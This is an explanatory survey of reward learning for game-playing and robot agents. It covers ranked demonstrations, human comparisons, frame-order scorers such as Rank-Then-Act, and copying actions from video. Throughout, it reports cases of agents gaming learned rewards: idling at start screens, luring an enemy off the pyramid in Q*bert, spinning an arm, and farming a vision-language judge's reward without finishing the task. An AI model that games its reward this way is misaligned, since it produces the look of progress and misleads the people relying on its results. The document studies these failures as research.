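| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

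T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games when trained on correct rankings, and in five when trained on the workers' rankings. These results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The play in the recordings was also poor. In Seaquest, T-REX scored 747 points to the best recording's 600, but the expert in the earlier study averaged over 74,000.

The Q\*bert score is the most impressive but the least informative, because the learned reward matched the real score poorly. The agent had found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the pyramid, which never happened in the recordings. In Pong, the reward model rewarded long games in which neither side gained much of an advantage, similar to the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw.

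Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, twelve for each of five games, ranked by score. T-REX did far better than the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 points against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Both are maze games, like Hero, in which the player has to balance several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. A single rank for a whole recording may not provide enough information to separate those aims.

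On simulated robots, T-REX also worked with recordings in the order in which a learning program had produced them, without any other ranking.

### D-REX: rankings made with noise

Many collections of recordings have no ranking, or contain runs too similar to rank. D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced later in 2019, generates worse runs that it can rank. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then makes that policy press random buttons a fraction ε of the time. For Atari games, it generates 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from ε = 0.02 to ε = 1. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

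If the copied policy chooses the best input with probability β, and there are so many inputs that a random press is almost never the best one, the chance of a mistake at each step is about

1 − β(1 − ε).

When β is 0.8, the policy makes mistakes on 20% of steps without noise, 40% with ε at 0.25, and nearly all steps with ε at 1. Events that become rarer as noise increases, such as clearing a row of bricks, probably earn reward. Those that are equally common at every noise level probably don't matter, so in principle the learned reward should ignore clocks.

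D-REX might have learned only to reward staying alive, so Brown and colleagues trained another agent that received 1 point for every step, whatever happened in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
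| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In every game but Pong, D-REX outscored both the best demonstration and an agent rewarded only for making the episode last. But that agent also outscored the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that a program has inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing.

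Some agents trained with D-REX also did nothing, much as playfun paused Tetris. They stayed at the start screen to collect the small positive reward that the reward model often gave for being alive. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings in which nobody presses anything and ranking them last. They admit that this puts some knowledge of games into the method.

The assumption that noise makes play worse also has exceptions. A copied policy with no noise often got stuck, which is why the lowest noise level was 0.02 instead of 0. In Breakout, for example, the policy might never press the button that releases a new ball. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

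### Features that accompany good play

Every method in this family is also vulnerable to what researchers call *causal confusion*. A comparison records which clip is better but not why, so the reward model can learn to reward anything that tends to appear in the better clips. If the better Mario clips all come from underground levels, a black background predicts the labels as well as progress does.

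The problem may not show up when the reward model is tested on comparisons it hasn't seen, which is the usual check. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They produced the clips by adding noise to good policies, as D-REX does, and labelled them with the true reward.

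| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the reward model gave a higher total to the failing policy than to the successful one, so poor training of the agents can't explain these results. In the reaching task, high-reward moments in the training clips happened to involve slightly faster movement, and the agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward movement further in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

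In each case, the clips weren't varied enough to separate the wrong feature from the right one, and the agent's search for the highest reward led it into situations the clips didn't show.

Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to see what made this worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, drastically improved performance on the reaching task. Errors in the labels left accuracy on unseen comparisons high but made the resulting policies much worse. When the reward model's inputs left out the food in the feeding task, success dropped from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward did well without that information, so its absence harmed the reward inference rather than the robot's control.

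Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid games to produce the same fault. In some of them, the character carries a glass of water that ripples when the character moves. In the recordings, good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so still water is a sign of success. But the water is also still when the character stops anywhere else, so an agent that has learned to seek still water can stand in a corner instead of going to the goal. Standard training on comparisons succeeded in some training runs and failed completely in others, depending on which feature the reward model had learned.

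### Proposed remedies

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalizing the agent for straying from the situations in the training clips, but performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. Other proposals add information about why one stretch of play is better than another.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti choose comparisons by selecting the run whose rank is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the reward. The labeller then places that run in a single ordered list, which implies a comparison with every run already there. In a game with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, with much less variation between experimental runs. The statistical evidence is modest, with five experimental runs per method, and every method failed on one of the six games. Labelling errors could also do more harm, since one misplaced run produces many wrong comparisons.

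*Ask for reasons.* Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, pair each choice with a short explanation. Suppose every preferred clip shows a robot picking up a large red box instead of a small blue one. The words "because it picks up the large box" identify size as the reason. A language model turns the explanation into a vector ψ, and the reward model represents the clip as a vector φ. The method splits φ into the part that points along ψ,

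φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

and the remainder. It then trains the part along ψ to account for the choice, while limiting how much the remainder can contribute. When the researchers changed the test conditions so that the accidental features no longer helped, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of rival methods. These were robot tasks, but a viewer could just as easily say "because Mario survived".

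*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models for language models with added pairs labelled as ties, so that they learn to ignore misleading features such as the length of an answer. A tie sets μ to ½, and the Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the two stretches have equal total predicted reward. In a game, an experimenter could make such pairs by editing memory to change the background colour without changing the play. This works only for features that someone has thought to test.

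### Games in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mainly tried to get more out of fewer comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses the running scores that people give an agent as they watch it. It converts each person's scores into comparisons, fits a separate reward model for each person and combines the models' votes on which stretches were better. Voting should reduce the effect of individual errors, but not of a preference that everyone shares, such as a dislike of seeing the character die.

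*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes an Atari experiment with real people, although its main experiments use simulated robots. The method learns from a fixed collection of play without rewards. It trains several estimates of value and asks for a comparison between the two stretches whose difference in value the estimates disagree on most. This avoids wasting questions on parts of the game that a good player would never visit.

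To limit reward hacking, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.7 in the standard settings, for the 30% of cases where its value estimates vary most. A reward five steps away then counts for 17% of its size instead of 95%, so a mistaken prediction has less influence on earlier choices. Real but distant rewards also count for less, and performance on the robot tasks fell when the researchers applied the lower factor too widely.

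Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 in total, about a ninth of Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule. OPRIDE beat four other preference-based methods on all five games:

| Game | Best other method | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Breakout | 153.7 | 256.7 |
| Q\*bert | 8,294 | 13,535 |
| Seaquest | 2,941 | 3,478 |
| Asterix | 357 | 427 |

OPRIDE's Breakout score is three times the one Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018, and its Seaquest score is seven times theirs. The studies aren't directly comparable because the 2018 agents generated their own play as they learned, while OPRIDE started with an existing collection of play. OPRIDE's 3,478 points in Seaquest are still less than 5% of the expert's average in the 2018 study.

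## Using the order of video frames as a measure of progress

Asking people to compare clips takes time, but the order of frames in any video provides comparisons without human labeling. If the player is competent, a later frame is usually closer to the goal than an earlier one. A 4,000-frame recording contains about eight million pairs of frames, each with a known order.

Learnfun relies on the same assumption when it looks for bytes whose values never fall. A method based on video needs neither memory snapshots nor the player's inputs, and the progress signal at frame t of a recording with T frames is t/T. Extending this signal to new play is harder, because the program must work out from the picture alone how far the character has got.

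Strictly, the assumption is about values rather than rewards. In the small platform game, where only touching the flag earns a reward, each step towards the flag raises the value, so the order of the frames in a perfect run matches the order of their values. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) justifies the assumption by supposing that every state earns a positive reward, but this doesn't guarantee that values rise. A player who earns 1 point per step forever has the same value throughout.

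### Checkpoints along a YouTube video

*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used frame order to train agents on three Atari games with very rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come after about 100 steps. With 18 possible inputs per step, there are about 10¹²⁵ sequences of that length, so an agent pressing buttons at random has almost no chance of finding the right one.

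Videos of people playing show how to get through a game, but an agent can't directly compare its own screen with them. The videos differ in size and colour, and some have text or a picture of the player overlaid on the game. People also play at different speeds, so the 500th frame of one video may show the same point in the game as the 900th frame of another.

Aytar and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an *embedding*, so that matching moments in different videos get similar lists. The network learned from two tasks that need no human labels:

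- *Frame to frame.* Given two frames from the same video, estimate how far apart they are, choosing from six ranges between 0 and 200 frames.
- *Frame to sound.* Given a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack, estimate how far apart they are. Atari games tend to make a sound when the character jumps or picks something up, so this task draws the network's attention to important objects.

The agent received no audio because the Atari emulator didn't provide any. To test the embedding, the researchers matched a frame in one video to its nearest neighbour in another, then matched that neighbour back to the first video. The second match was within one frame of the original 44% of the time, compared with 31% for raw pixels.

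They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames in a single video. The agent earns 0.5 points when its screen is similar enough to the next checkpoint or the one after. It can't collect the same checkpoint twice, so pacing and waiting earn nothing. If the player in the video goes back for a key, the agent earns points for going back too.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
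| Earlier agent with demonstrations, including inputs and rewards | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoints and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

Without a video, the same learning program scored nothing in the first two games. With checkpoints based on raw pixels, the program scored 17,000 points in Private Eye but made no progress in the other two games, so the embedding was essential there.

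The average human score is a low standard, since the expert whom Ibarz and colleagues recruited averaged 33,220 points in Montezuma's Revenge and one of the YouTube players reached 242,900. The test games differed only in an initial wait of 1 to 30 steps, so the agents may have partly memorised a sequence of inputs, as the Brute did.

These scores were records in 2018 but aren't any more. In 2019, an algorithm called Go-Explore, which returns to promising saved states and explores from there, averaged over 650,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. It used some hand-written knowledge of the game but no video.

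### Asking a model to order shuffled frames

A vision-language model is trained on so many images that it may be able to estimate progress in a task without further training. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, tested this on videos of robots. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a description of the task and 30 frames, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame.

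When the frames were in order, the model's progress percentages rose steadily even if the robot failed. The model could produce a plausible answer from each frame's place in the list, without using the image. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames to remove this shortcut.

The first frame stays in place and shows the model where the video begins. Without it, the model often couldn't distinguish a video from its reverse, since a video of a robot closing a drawer looks much like a reversed video of one opening it. The prompt, which appears in *ROVER* (2025), also states that the robot may lack skill, and allows negative percentages for frames further from success than the first.

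GVL measures agreement between the predicted order and the true one with *Spearman's rank correlation*. For n frames without ties, let d be the difference between a frame's true and predicted positions. The correlation is then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose four frames have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model predicts 1, 3, 2, 4. The differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

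A perfect prediction gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Random guesses average 0.

Ma and colleagues also used the correlation to judge whether an attempt had succeeded, reasoning that frames from a failed attempt should be hard to put in order. In six simulated tasks, classifying attempts with a correlation above 0.5 as successes was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. When the frames were not shuffled, successes and failures had similar correlations.

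A low figure can also mean that the model doesn't understand the task. On 250 difficult two-handed tasks that people performed by controlling robots, the median correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example. Ma and colleagues warn that the measure suits tasks with a single natural order and may fail on repetitive ones such as stirring.

### Learning to rank pairs of frames

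Rank2Reward trains its own network to score frames instead of prompting an existing model. It picks two frames from the same demonstration, labels the later one as better, and fits the scores with the same Bradley–Terry loss used to learn from human preferences.

The resulting scores are reliable only near the demonstrated path. In one test, 20 demonstrations ran from the top left to the bottom right of a simple maze. The network also gave high scores to places the demonstrator never visited, so an agent that always moved towards a higher score might not reach the exit.

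Yang and colleagues added a classifier that estimates the probability, D(s), that a state came from the demonstrations rather than the agent. If u(s) is the ranking network's score, the reward is

r(s) = log[1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))] + α log[D(s) / (1 − D(s))],

where α sets how strongly the agent should stay near the demonstrations. The first term favours moving forward, and the second lowers the reward in unfamiliar places. On a real robot, this combination learned to sweep every object off a table, while an agent trained with the classifier alone left 60% of them behind. The price is that the reward also discourages good routes that the demonstrator didn't use.

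### Rank-Then-Act

Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, applied the idea to Game Boy games. Their method first trains a vision-language model, the *scorer*, to order frames from expert videos:

1. Take a clip of 15 frames and keep the first in place as the *anchor*.
2. Shuffle the other 14.
3. Ask the model to describe each shuffled frame and give it a rank, with higher ranks for later frames.
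4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these ranks and the true order, and use it as the model's reward. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and makes the better-than-average answers more likely. For most videos, the correlation passed 0.9 within 300 training steps.

The researchers then freeze the scorer and use it to train an agent. Every 15 steps, they take the agent's last 15 frames, keep the oldest as the anchor and shuffle the rest. The scorer ranks the shuffled frames, and the agent's reward is the correlation between these ranks and the frames' true order. They do this with two shuffles and average the results to reduce noise. The reward is 0 on all other steps, and the agent receives no reward from the game itself.

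Using a correlation avoids having to decide how many points a given amount of progress is worth. Learnfun's value fractions place a moment on a scale covering the whole recording, whereas Rank-Then-Act's reward depends only on whether the last 15 frames seem to be going forwards.

The main tests used three levels of Catrap, a puzzle game, and the opening of a Kirby platform game, up to the first boss. Catrap's levels 4 and 6 require the player to back out of dead ends. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five training runs:

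| Source of the agent's reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer without training, as in GVL | 47 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rank2Reward | 60 | 20 | 13 | – |
| True success signal at the end of the level | 50 | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100 | 72 | 32 | 7 |

In Catrap, Rank-Then-Act even beat the true success signal, which provides no feedback until the agent finishes a level. In Kirby it did worse, with a 7% success rate against 40% for the true signal. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on level 4 and 27 on level 6.

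The frequent rewards made a large difference to this agent, which was itself a vision-language model. When it received a single correlation as its reward at the end of each attempt, its success on level 2 dropped to 33%, and it never finished level 4 or 6. With the same single reward, a small neural network without pretraining solved levels 2 and 4 every time, so the scorer can guide an agent that starts with no knowledge of games.

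### Uneven transfer between levels

A scorer would be of little use if it worked only on the level in its training video. Maksyuta and colleagues therefore trained scorers on individual Catrap levels and measured how well each one ordered frames from the other levels.

How well a scorer transferred between two levels depended on which one it was trained on. A scorer trained on level 5 reached a correlation of 0.58 on level 2, but one trained on level 2 reached only 0.02 on level 5. Nearly all the scorers did well on level 1, the simplest. Training on all eight levels together usually helped, but that scorer reached only 0.15 on level 8, compared with 0.88 for one trained on level 8 alone.

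They also trained a scorer on 70 Game Boy playthroughs from YouTube, none of them of Catrap or Kirby. Its correlations on the eight Catrap levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 and averaged 0.40. Agents trained with it did surprisingly well, as did those whose scorer had never seen a game. These figures are percentages of successful attempts over three training runs:

| Videos used to train the scorer | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
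|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 other Game Boy playthroughs | 100 | 47 | 60 | 20 |
| One full playthrough of Catrap | 100 | 47 | 60 | 7 |
| Simulated robot tasks | 100 | 87 | 53 | 13 |
| People assembling sofas | 100 | 7 | 20 | 0 |

The scorer trained on the 70 playthroughs had a correlation of only 0.31 on level 2, yet every agent trained with it solved that level. A scorer apparently doesn't need to order an expert's frames accurately to guide an agent.

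One possible explanation is that the scorer ranks frames by how different they look from the anchor. A model can follow this rule without knowing the goal, so it could learn the rule from videos of robots or sofas and apply it to Catrap. The scorer would then reward an agent for moving steadily away from where it was 15 frames earlier, which may be enough to find the exit of an easy level.

Playing an expert's video backwards, with its last frame as the anchor, would test this explanation. A scorer that measures progress should give a correlation near −1, while one that measures only difference from the anchor should give a correlation near 1.

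Maksyuta and colleagues ran a related test on a robot opening a door and a point moving through a maze. They joined forward and reversed pieces of a recording, so the movement went back and forth without overall progress. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising, so the scorer must have penalised backward movement less than it rewarded forward movement. Windows of about three to five seconds largely removed the false gains, and longer ones gave almost no signal until the task was nearly finished. They chose 15 frames for the games as a compromise, but didn't repeat the back-and-forth test on a game.

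### Backtracking, dead ends and waiting

A competent player may have to go back for a key. Later frames are still closer to the goal, so their order labels progress correctly, but the images may not show that progress. The character passes the same spot with and without the key, and a model that scores single frames can tell the two moments apart only if the key or an inventory is visible. Some units in the network that Aytar and colleagues trained responded strongly to the inventory. If nothing on the screen shows whether the player has the key, no method that scores single frames can recover that information.

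If the player went back because of a wrong turn, the label itself is wrong. Shuffling doesn't help, because it doesn't change which frames the program treats as later.

Dead ends are a problem because good recordings seldom contain them. Maksyuta and colleagues applied a scorer trained on another level to level 3 of Catrap. It gave 0.66 to a character that walked steadily left into a dead end, not far below the 0.77 that a well-trained scorer gave to a successful run. Pacing back and forth scored −0.04.

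An agent that searches for high scores will tend to find mistakes like the one at the dead end. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot using a vision-language model's judgement of whether the robot had finished a task. The robot collected more and more reward without ever finishing. They used a few demonstrations to rewrite the model's instructions so that it gave fewer false positives.

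Waiting is less of a problem for Rank-Then-Act than for playfun. If the screen doesn't change, the scorer has no basis for ordering the frames, so the correlation averages 0. But Rank-Then-Act also doesn't reward waiting when it is the right move, such as when an enemy is passing.

Even a scorer that always knew the character's true position would leave a loophole. Suppose the character moves forward for the first 13 of the 14 ranked frames, then dies and returns to the start in the last one. The first 13 frames are each one place out and the last is 13 places out, so Σd² is 13 + 169 = 182 and

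ρ = 1 − (6 × 182) / (14 × 195) = 0.6.

An agent could repeat this in every window and earn 0.6 each time without making progress. A potential-based reward would cancel the gain when the character returned to the start.

### Clocks on the screen

Shuffling hides a frame's position in the list but doesn't change the image. If the game displays the elapsed time, a scorer can use it to order the frames. A countdown works just as well, because a network can learn that smaller numbers come later. Shuffling may even make a scorer more likely to rely on the clock, since it removes position as an easier clue.

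Maksyuta and colleagues cropped the Game Boy videos from 360 rows of pixels to 330 to remove clues such as the completion time and number of lives. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on a person noticing the clock. Cropping also removes the clearest sign that the character has died.

Other clocks, such as a darkening sky or a background that scrolls at a constant speed, are harder to crop out. Patashu's test for clocks in memory would work here too. An experimenter could record the screen without touching the controller, then use the scorer to order the frames. If the order is right, something other than the player's actions is revealing the time. Moving backgrounds can also hide real progress. In one Kirby example, a scorer trained on a level from another game gave a score of only 0.15 when the character was clearly advancing.

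### Copying actions from video

A program can also learn what to press from video, as OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) showed with Minecraft in 2022. Paid contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their inputs. VPT used such recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers what the player pressed at a given moment from the surrounding frames. This model then labelled YouTube videos, and VPT trained a policy to copy the inferred inputs.

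Inferring a player's input is easier than choosing one, because the model is given the result. If the view swings left between two frames, the player probably moved the mouse left, whatever their goal.

However, overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions. If a player jumps in 2% of frames, a model that never predicts a jump is right about the jump button 98% of the time. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for often reporting only overall accuracy. They evaluated each key separately in the racing game Trackmania, then applied the same method to Cyberpunk 2077, where it worked much better for some game mechanics than others.

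Later systems extended copying beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model, trained on varied desktop recordings, that can infer inputs even in games absent from its training data. *Game-TARS* was trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. Magne and colleagues masked the on-screen controllers during training so that the policy couldn't read the player's inputs from them. Training first on many games improved success on an unfamiliar game by up to 52% compared with training only on that game's data.

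Some newer systems don't need human input labels. *ASH* (Schneider, 2026) describes an agent that trains an inverse dynamics model on its own play whenever it gets stuck, then uses the model to learn from relevant internet videos. Over eight hours, the agent reached an average of 11.2 of 12 milestones in Pokémon Emerald and 9.9 of 12 in a Zelda game. The strongest alternative got stuck at 9.3 and 7.8.

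*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen et al., 2026) extends this idea with a system called Mirror. One model, trained on video, predicts the frames that would come next if an expert were playing. A second model predicts which inputs would produce those frames, and the agent tries them. These inputs are often wrong at first, but each attempt records what they actually did, so even failed attempts provide correct training examples. Randomly varying the inputs helps the agent get past steps it hasn't yet mastered.

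Mirror learned without rewards or recorded inputs, and after 140 hours of play it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of hour-long Minecraft episodes. Dreamer V3, a reinforcement learning agent, did so in 1.7% after the same amount of play, even though it had rewards and simplified controls. Mirror still did clearly better when Ryu and colleagues used Dreamer V3's stricter test rules. A version of Mirror trained on recorded human inputs found diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4.

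Mirror did receive some help with the goal from a hand-written program, which read the character's inventory and health and gave the video model the next item to get. Without rewards or recorded inputs, Mirror never reached diamonds. Ryu and colleagues blame this partly on the video model, which had few examples of how to recover from Mirror's mistakes.

### What a progress reward adds to copying

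A progress reward can help a program decide which parts of a demonstration to copy. Ma and colleagues multiplied the importance of each recorded action by

exp(τ(vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)),

where vₖ is GVL's estimate of progress before the action, vₖ₊₁ is the estimate after it and τ sets the strength of the effect. With τ at 5, an action that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged.

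This method was tested on seven real robot tasks, with ten attempts at each. Success rose on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. The two that got worse had the lowest correlations between estimated progress and time, probably because the camera didn't show enough detail. Checking that correlation beforehand would therefore help decide whether to use the weights.

A progress reward also lets an agent keep learning after it has copied the recordings. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to place each frame on an 11-point scale of progress, labelling the frame by its time in the video. The model chose the correct point only 14% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Even so, its rewards improved simulated robots that had started by imitating demonstrations, and worked better than rewards based on success alone or on comparing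 two frames.

An agent that copies an expert can also improve on the recorded inputs without a separate reward. Mirror beat its expert by 25% in the Atari game Zaxxon and by 10% in Assault. The expert often pressed fire when no shot could come out, and Mirror copied the effects on the screen rather than the wasted presses. But its video model must still show what an expert would do from wherever the agent ends up, whereas a progress reward only has to indicate whether the agent's own attempt is going well.

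The largest gain from adding rewards to a game-playing agent trained to copy people came from hand-written rewards. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to copy human play, then let it practise in 16 artificial games that awarded points for things like hitting targets and reaching checkpoints. The model's success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks rose from 10.5% to 38.3%, although none of the practice games was Minecraft. Most of the gain was in combat, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. On resource-gathering tasks, it rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%.

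An experiment could replace those points with Rank-Then-Act's correlations and keep the same practice games and starting model. This would measure how much of the improvement a reward inferred from video could provide.

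## Whether this counts as learning

A network that practises in one set of games and then plays better in another has clearly learned something. Murphy's programs are harder to classify. Learnfun runs once and produces a file of weighted orderings. Playfun then searches for hours or days and produces only a list of button presses. People who disagree about whether this is learning are often thinking of different programs.

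### Two arguments about Murphy's programs

The argument that the system learns is about the goal:

1. A program learns if it uses data to choose among many possible rules, and the chosen rules then work in cases that the data doesn't contain.
2. Learnfun uses a recording to choose about 110 orderings from an enormous number of possible ones.
3. Those orderings guided Mario to the end of World 1-2, which the recording only enters.
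4. So learnfun learns what counts as progress.

Premise 3 is open to doubt because Murphy never ran playfun with a meaningless objective for comparison, and the search might have got through the level even with one. The coin ledge is some evidence against this, since Mario stayed stuck there with more searching but got off once the weights were corrected.

The argument that the system doesn't learn is about skill:

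1. A program learns to play only if playing leaves it with something that makes its later play better.
2. A playfun run leaves only a list of inputs, and the next run starts again with random futures and the human player's motifs.
3. The list works only on an exact copy of the machine, from the same starting point.
4. So playfun doesn't learn to play.

Premise 2 has an exception within a single run, because playfun raises the weights of motifs that seem to help. Murphy says the purpose is to "learn which sequences tend to work well for us". But the program can only reweight chunks of the human's play and can't add sequences it discovers. When several copies of the emulator share the work, only the master program updates the weights, and the helpers keep generating random motifs from the original weights.

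One could test whether the reweighting is learning by starting playfun at World 1-2 twice, once with the original weights and once with the weights it had after finishing 1-1. If the second run gets further in the same computing time, playfun has learned something from the first level. Murphy suspects that the reweighting is unnecessary, so he would probably expect little difference.

Both conclusions can be true, and Murphy makes much the same distinction. After explaining how learnfun saves its orderings and motifs, he writes, "This concludes the learning we do from the example input". He describes the rest as using them to play.

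### The reactions in 2013

On TASVideos, Nach complained that the press was treating Murphy's program as news when it did only a fraction of what BisqBot could already do. AnS, another emulator developer, answered that the site's own bots were heavily engineered for particular games, while Murphy had found a criterion that seemed to work for many, though not very well. Nach accepted that Murphy's program was more general, but objected that the news article presented it as an advance in automating a game when BisqBot had got further in Super Mario Bros.

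Nach was right about skill, but Patashu was comparing where the programs' goals came from. BisqBot had hand-written goals, whereas Murphy's program "watches you play and assigns itself its goals". That slightly overstates the program's role, because Murphy had designed learnfun to look for numbers that go up.

Another member wanted to see what the program would do with an expert run that finishes the game in under five minutes. Patashu doubted that it would do better than with other good play, since learnfun takes only the rising values and common inputs from a recording. This would be a serious limitation in a program that learns from demonstrations, but Patashu may have been too pessimistic. A run that fast uses warp pipes to reach World 8, so learnfun could include the world number in its orderings, which it couldn't do with Murphy's own recording.

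Murphy's learnfun needs a recording of human play, and playfun builds its moves out of a human's button presses. A Phys.org article, *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games* (Yirka, 2013), nevertheless contrasted Murphy's code with programs that learn how humans play and then mimic them. It said the code examines memory and uses it "to teach itself" to succeed. Murphy mentions a version of playfun that would teach itself, but only as future work.

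Gary Marcus, a psychologist, saw the programs as a step towards flexibility. His New Yorker essay, as it appears in Metanexus' *Can Super Mario Save Artificial Intelligence?*, opens by contrasting IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-show program Watson with an ordinary ten-year-old. Each machine excelled only at the game IBM built it for, while the child can learn any number of games fairly well. Siegel (2013), in *Can Super Mario save artificial intelligence?*, quotes a passage about Murphy's machine, which "could learn to play not one game but many" without specialised knowledge of any of them.

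The passage is also wrong that the program reached the end of Super Mario Bros. Murphy doubted that it could, because Worlds 7-4 and 8-4 contain puzzles that can't be solved by running right and avoiding obstacles. The comparison with a child has a deeper problem, which is that Murphy's programs use a general procedure but carry no experience from one game to the next. A child who has played Mario starts Adventure Island with an advantage, because running, jumping and avoiding pits work in much the same way.

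### Performance that improves with experience

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives a standard definition: a program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, as measured by P, improves with E.

For learnfun, the task T could be deciding which of two unfamiliar moments of play is further along, the performance measure P the share of correct answers, and the experience E the recording. Without a recording, learnfun has no orderings, so its answers would be no better than chance. With a minute of recorded play, it produces a measure of progress good enough to steer Mario through two levels. Learnfun therefore meets the definition, but only in a comparison between a minute of play and none.

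A proper test would run learnfun on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 frames and check each result against the world, level and position in later levels. The scores might not rise steadily with the number of frames, because a longer recording eliminates more bytes that rose by coincidence but also contains more of the backward steps that can disqualify Mario's position.

A memorised sequence of inputs can pass Mitchell's test if the task is defined narrowly enough. For playfun, T is playing the game and E is its own play. If T means playing Super Mario Bros. from one exact starting state, the saved inputs count as an improvement, because a second run could replay them in seconds and continue from there. The same inputs would be almost useless if T also included starting half a second later.

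Mario returned to the coin ledge after losing all his lives, but this is only weak evidence that playfun learns little from its failures. With the faulty weights, even a program that learned well from its own play might have sent him back.

### Sticky controls and Go-Explore

Atari researchers had the same argument about agents that exploit determinism. The random repeats that ruined the Brute's memorised sequence on Asterix are now known as *sticky actions*, or sticky controls. If the emulator repeats the previous input with probability 0.25, the chance that a sequence with n changes of input goes through without a delay is

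0.75ⁿ.

For 20 changes this is 0.003, or about one attempt in 300. Unlike a fixed list of inputs, a policy can respond to a late jump because it chooses the next input based on the state it has reached.

Sticky controls widen the class of tasks, which exposes memorised sequences but doesn't show whether an agent has learned. Playfun's saved inputs would fail the test, but Playfun itself might do fairly well because it makes a new plan every ten frames from wherever Mario is. Although its optimistic scores would be less reliable, it could handle many of the delays without having learned anything from earlier play. To rule this out, the experimenter would also have to remove the save states at test time.

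The dispute over Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues announced in 2018, was mainly about save states. Critics objected that rival agents couldn't restore promising states and had to play back to them from the start each time. They also objected that many of those agents had played with sticky controls, which the first Go-Explore results did not include.

Ecoffet and colleagues replied that training and testing are separate. A robot can practise in a simulator that allows restarts if the finished policy works in an unpredictable world. Go-Explore's second stage therefore trains a neural network from the best sequences found, adding randomness so that the network can't rely on exact timing. The average of over 650,000 points comes from tests of these networks with sticky controls. A later version dropped the restarts and learned to play its way back to promising states.

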